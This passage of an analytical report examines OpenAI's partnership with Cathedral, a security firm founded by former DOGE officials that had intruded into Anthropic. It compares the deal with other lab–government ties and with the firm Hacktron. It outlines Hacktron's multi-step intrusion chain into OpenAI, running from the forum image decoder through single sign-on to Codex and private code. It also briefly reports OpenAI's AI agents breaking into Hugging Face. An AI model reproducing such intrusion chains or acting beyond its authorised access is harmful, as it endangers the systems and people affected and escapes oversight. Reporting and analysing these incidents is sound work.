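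Under the lifetime rule, if Kliger took a personal and substantial part in the Anthropic dispute, he can never lobby federal officials about that same dispute for Cathedral or OpenAI. The rule would not stop him from testing Anthropic's systems. Giving officials a report on Anthropic's weaknesses could break the rule, but only if Kliger himself contacted the officials to influence them in connection with the original dispute. Nobody has reported how Cathedral's draft reached the government, so there is no basis for saying that he broke the rule.

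On the known facts, Kliger's work for OpenAI looks legal under Section 207. But Congress wrote that law to stop former officials from using their influence on the government, and it barely addresses whether a company should trust someone who recently worked against its competitor.

### Former officials and government agents

A company run by former officials is still a private company. It acts for the government when an agency asks or pays it to do a particular job, but that doesn't make its other work government work.

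Whether officials instigated the intrusion matters legally. If they did, courts can treat a private company's search as the government's own, and the government normally needs a warrant to search a company's private files. Evidence that an agency asked Cathedral to get into Anthropic would therefore be much more significant than anything published so far. The public record shows only that officials learned of the findings. Anthropic also informed federal officials, so their knowledge does not establish who started the work.

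OpenAI's announcement of the partnership mentions no federal agency, and no report says that one asked for the work, is paying for it or will receive the results. But even without instructions, Cathedral has a reason to please its customers. If a federal customer asks how well OpenAI protects its model weights, a Cathedral employee who has just examined those protections will be tempted to answer. OpenAI can forbid Cathedral to share what it learns with any government customer except where the law requires it, but hasn't said whether the contract does so.

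## How the partnership compares with other ties between AI labs and government

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had closer ties to the federal government than any reported through the Cathedral partnership. They had recruited former intelligence officers, supplied models for use on classified networks, and signed a safety agreement with the White House. Working with former officials is therefore not unusual in itself, but this partnership is unusual because the officials came from DOGE and now run an outside company with its own federal customers.

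### Former officials on the payroll

The Financial Times reported on 24 November that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It cited a person familiar with each company's plans, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the details. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones.

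The CIA hires rest on an anonymous source, but several senior appointments are public:

- Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025.
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board.
- David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator, belong to a national security advisory council that Anthropic set up in 2025.
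- Dan Driscoll, who was Secretary of the Army until September 2026, joined OpenAI as an adviser in November.

The recruits from intelligence agencies mostly deal with a different threat from the one Cathedral tests for. Unlike most software engineers, a counter-intelligence officer knows how a foreign service plants or recruits an employee. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there "under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

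Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting the recording device that the company found in an executive conference room in October, so this is also an insider case. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw it as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access. Constantin lists it among the cases that drew Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage.

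The discovery of the device can't explain the whole hiring drive, because Mahairas joined OpenAI fourteen months earlier and Anthropic's council also predates it. Nor does a charge against one engineer show that a foreign government backed him. Cathedral would probably never have found a microphone in a conference room, but it might well find out how much one employee's login can access, which is close to what the researchers wanted AI companies to restrict.

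Driscoll is the most interesting comparison with Kliger because OpenAI announced his appointment on 2 November, the same day as the partnership. He advises on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, mainly for US allies. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he oversaw nearly a million soldiers and left the Pentagon after months of tension with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. He was a law-school classmate of Vice President Vance.

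Driscoll was far more senior in government than Kliger, left more recently, and now works for OpenAI itself. If Kliger's Pentagon job is a sign of OpenAI's political loyalties, Driscoll's is a stronger one. But Driscoll fell out with the defence secretary who blacklisted Anthropic, so it is hard to say which part of the administration his appointment was supposed to please.

### Models on classified networks

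Anthropic kept working with the intelligence agencies during its dispute with the Pentagon. In June, less than four months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a US official told the Associated Press that the company had worked with those agencies to test its Mythos model on the government's secure systems. The model found vulnerabilities within hours, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The tests were part of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can secure important software.

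Senator Mark Warner gave a more dramatic version, telling a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. But the official who spoke to the Associated Press said that a model that finds flaws within hours hasn't necessarily exploited them in that time. Cathedral's claim about its 12 hours inside Anthropic is ambiguous in the same way.

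The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the work as a red-team exercise, in which the agencies attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. The detailed account comes from one unnamed official, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. But Warner spoke on the record, so the tests very likely took place, whatever their results.

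That same month the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, still had permission to use Mythos on classified networks, so the department that had blacklisted Anthropic was also using its technology. Whether a lab and the administration are quarreling in public is therefore a poor guide to whether they work together, and public friendliness may be no more reliable as a sign.

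OpenAI's best-documented defence work is its February deal with the Pentagon to deploy its models on the department's classified network. OpenAI also works on the secure deployment of AI with two civilian bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes that work and mentions the voluntary agreements behind it.

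The labs have good commercial reasons to maintain friendly relations with the security agencies. In June Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the NSA's director decides which models the order covers, using tests that may be classified. Only a handful of companies attended the government's industry briefing on the framework, according to one of Fortune's sources, and smaller labs worried that the rules would entrench the big ones. Access to such briefings is worth much more to OpenAI than an acquaintance with Cathedral's founders.

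### Plans, pledges and auditors

OpenAI was arguing for something like the Cathedral partnership months before announcing it. On 29 April 2026 it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan for cyber defence that drew on conversations with federal officials and others. The plan centres on giving more "trusted actors" access to defensive AI tools. In August, OpenAI called on every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority. It asked governments and AI companies, including itself, to help with tools, funding and hands-on support, especially for critical infrastructure organisations with small budgets.

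These policy proposals also describe a market for OpenAI's products. A security firm that uses OpenAI's models to find flaws puts the plan into practice, regardless of who founded it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a more formal tie. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan that continues self-regulation and centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Before the text was public, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement.

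The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the six companies on 3 December to agree some. They are set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
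| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time without knowing exactly what the auditor should check.

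Cathedral has no reported role in the external audits. Neither Stan nor the Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions Cathedral or names an auditor for any of the six companies. Cathedral could conceivably be a candidate, because the White House wants controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and a firm whose AI agents break into systems should have some relevant expertise.

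But Cathedral would be a bad choice of auditor. It is supposed to help test fixes alongside OpenAI's engineers, so it might end up auditing its own work. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't fully disclose what it did last time, and is very unlikely to invite it back as an auditor.

If Cathedral were on the list in January, its appointment would also look bad because of who runs the task force. One vice chair is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Another is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which reportedly led Cathedral's funding round. Neither fact is evidence that anyone has tried to steer an audit towards Cathedral.

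### Hacktron, the closest comparison

On 6 November, four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI said it would work with another small security firm, Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that the work will test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. Nobody has reported a link between Hacktron and DOGE.

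Hacktron had already broken into OpenAI. Three Hacktron researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini (2026), describe in *Hacking OpenAI* how they did it on 25 July. They published the account in September, so this is presumably the "ethical hack" that Yildirim dates to that month. They went through a series of connected systems:

1. OpenAI's public forum ran on Discourse, a forum program made by another company, which accepts image uploads.
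2. Discourse handed those images to ImageMagick, which relied on a smaller program called libheif to decode some of them. The version of libheif in use lacked a security fix, and this gave the researchers a way into the forum.
3. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several services, took them from the forum to the ChatGPT accounts of several employees.
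4. Those accounts came with access to Codex, which was connected to the company's private code on GitHub.

What Hacktron did at OpenAI looks a lot like what Cathedral did at Anthropic three months later. Both firms started from software that the lab hadn't written and gained access to internal material. Hacktron arguably got further, since it reached the monorepo that OpenAI's staff had complained about, while Anthropic says Cathedral never reached its source code.

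Hacktron and Cathedral proved their access differently. Hacktron's researchers used an employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in OpenAI's internal repository. They write that they chose this method to show what they could do without learning anything sensitive. Cathedral's draft described the subject of some of Anthropic's Slack messages. Proposing a change inside another company's code is bold, but it gives the owner a record of the intrusion and doesn't involve reading secrets. On this evidence Hacktron was more careful, although the account is its own.

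OpenAI had also used outside testers before 2026. In March 2025 it took on SpecterOps, a venture-backed startup, to continuously simulate attacks on its systems, according to SecurityWeek. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened (OpenAI, 2026). It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved.

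| | Cathedral | Hacktron | SpecterOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | 2 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 | March 2025 |
| Work for OpenAI | Challenging its defences in the next sprint | Testing connections to outside services | Continuous simulated attacks on corporate, cloud and production systems |
| Earlier break-in at an AI lab | Anthropic | OpenAI | None reported |
| Founders from DOGE | All four | None reported | None reported |

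Hacktron's case also weakens the complaint that OpenAI rewarded Cathedral for attacking a competitor, since OpenAI seems willing to work with people who have embarrassed an AI lab, including OpenAI itself. However, OpenAI could see exactly what Hacktron had done by reading its own logs, and it couldn't check Cathedral's actions at Anthropic in the same way.

### Did OpenAI want to please the administration?

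With this partnership, OpenAI may have been moving closer to the Trump administration, making an ordinary purchase of security testing, or scoring a point against Anthropic. All three explanations could be partly true. The most useful evidence would be something that one explanation predicts and the others don't.

No official is known to have publicly welcomed the partnership, and no agency is known to be due to receive the test results. If OpenAI had picked Cathedral for its connections, someone in government should have gained something or at least noticed. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have mentioned the founders' government service. Its post describes Kliger only as Cathedral's chief executive and co-founder, leaving out his months at the Pentagon. OpenAI filed the post under "Security" on its website and Driscoll's appointment under "Global Affairs".

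The Pentagon deal in February, the accord in September and Driscoll's appointment on the same day form a pattern that supporters of this reading can cite. But that pattern makes Cathedral less necessary, because OpenAI already supplies the Pentagon and meets the White House's task force. A startup a few months old would add little access. Anthropic signed the same accord and works with the same intelligence agencies, and nobody takes that as proof that it has settled its dispute with Hegseth.

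A weaker version, in which OpenAI's executives liked the idea of having more friends in Washington, is almost impossible to test, because outsiders would see the same things whether or not it were true. The fact that nobody can rule it out is not a reason to believe it.

Stronger evidence for the political reading would include a joint bid by OpenAI and Cathedral for a federal contract, or any sign that an official had recommended Cathedral. Records showing that OpenAI's security staff had compared several firms and chosen Cathedral on technical grounds would be strong evidence against that reading.

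### Or was it just buying security testing?

This reading predicts that OpenAI would sign similar firms with no political connections, give each a job that fits its record, and do so as part of existing work. Hacktron fits the first two predictions very well. Within one week OpenAI announced arrangements with two small firms, each of which had recently got into a leading AI lab through third-party software. Neither choice would seem odd to someone who saw only the firms' technical records.

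OpenAI was also already working on its security. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that covered more than 100 service areas and preceded the Cathedral sprint. At the Black Hat security conference in August, an OpenAI speaker said that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to detect and prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI evidently wanted help with security well before anyone outside knew that Cathedral had been inside Anthropic.

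OpenAI has named SpecterOps and Hacktron, as well as Cathedral, as testers of its security, although one objection is that companies don't usually announce this. OpenAI also has a product to promote, and a post about outside experts attacking it with its own models is good advertising for its Daybreak programme. Daybreak gives approved security firms access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models for use in their own products and client work, and since August a higher tier has offered a more powerful model, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). It is not publicly known whether Cathedral belongs to Daybreak.

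The word "purchase" may also be wrong, because nobody has reported that money changed hands. The partnership may have come about through a shared investor. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia have both invested in OpenAI and, reportedly, in Cathedral, and venture capital firms often introduce their companies to one another. In that case, the partnership would be normal by Silicon Valley's standards but not the result of a careful search.

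Even so, this reading fits the known facts best. The clearest test would be to compare Cathedral's contract with Hacktron's. If the two firms get similar access and limits on what they may keep, the DOGE connection probably made no difference. If Cathedral gets broader access with less vetting, or never does much testing, something other than security must have influenced the choice.

### Or was it aimed at Anthropic?

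The timing is the main reason to suspect this. OpenAI announced the partnership a week after the Washington Post's story and about two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. Bad news about a company's security is especially costly just before it sells stock to the public, and the partnership gave reporters a reason to repeat the story, as Gizmodo did in its headline.

But OpenAI also had a technical reason to want Cathedral, which had just hacked Anthropic, OpenAI's closest equivalent. OpenAI could have chosen Cathedral because of that hack without being hostile to Anthropic.

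Rivalry may have made the choice more enjoyable for some people at OpenAI, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason. A hostile OpenAI would probably have contrasted its own security with its rival's, or at least named the rival, and it did neither. Four days later, it announced a partnership with Hacktron, a firm best known for getting into OpenAI. A company trying to make its competitor look careless would probably have waited longer before drawing attention to its own security lapse.

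Evidence that Cathedral's staff had discussed Anthropic's Slack messages with anyone at OpenAI would change this assessment completely, but none has appeared.

The most useful missing fact is when the two companies first spoke. If they were already talking in September, before Cathedral disclosed anything to Anthropic, OpenAI can hardly have been reacting to the news. If OpenAI first contacted Cathedral on 27 October, the day after the Post's story, the intrusion almost certainly prompted the call, though the date alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI wanted Cathedral's skill or wanted to embarrass Anthropic.
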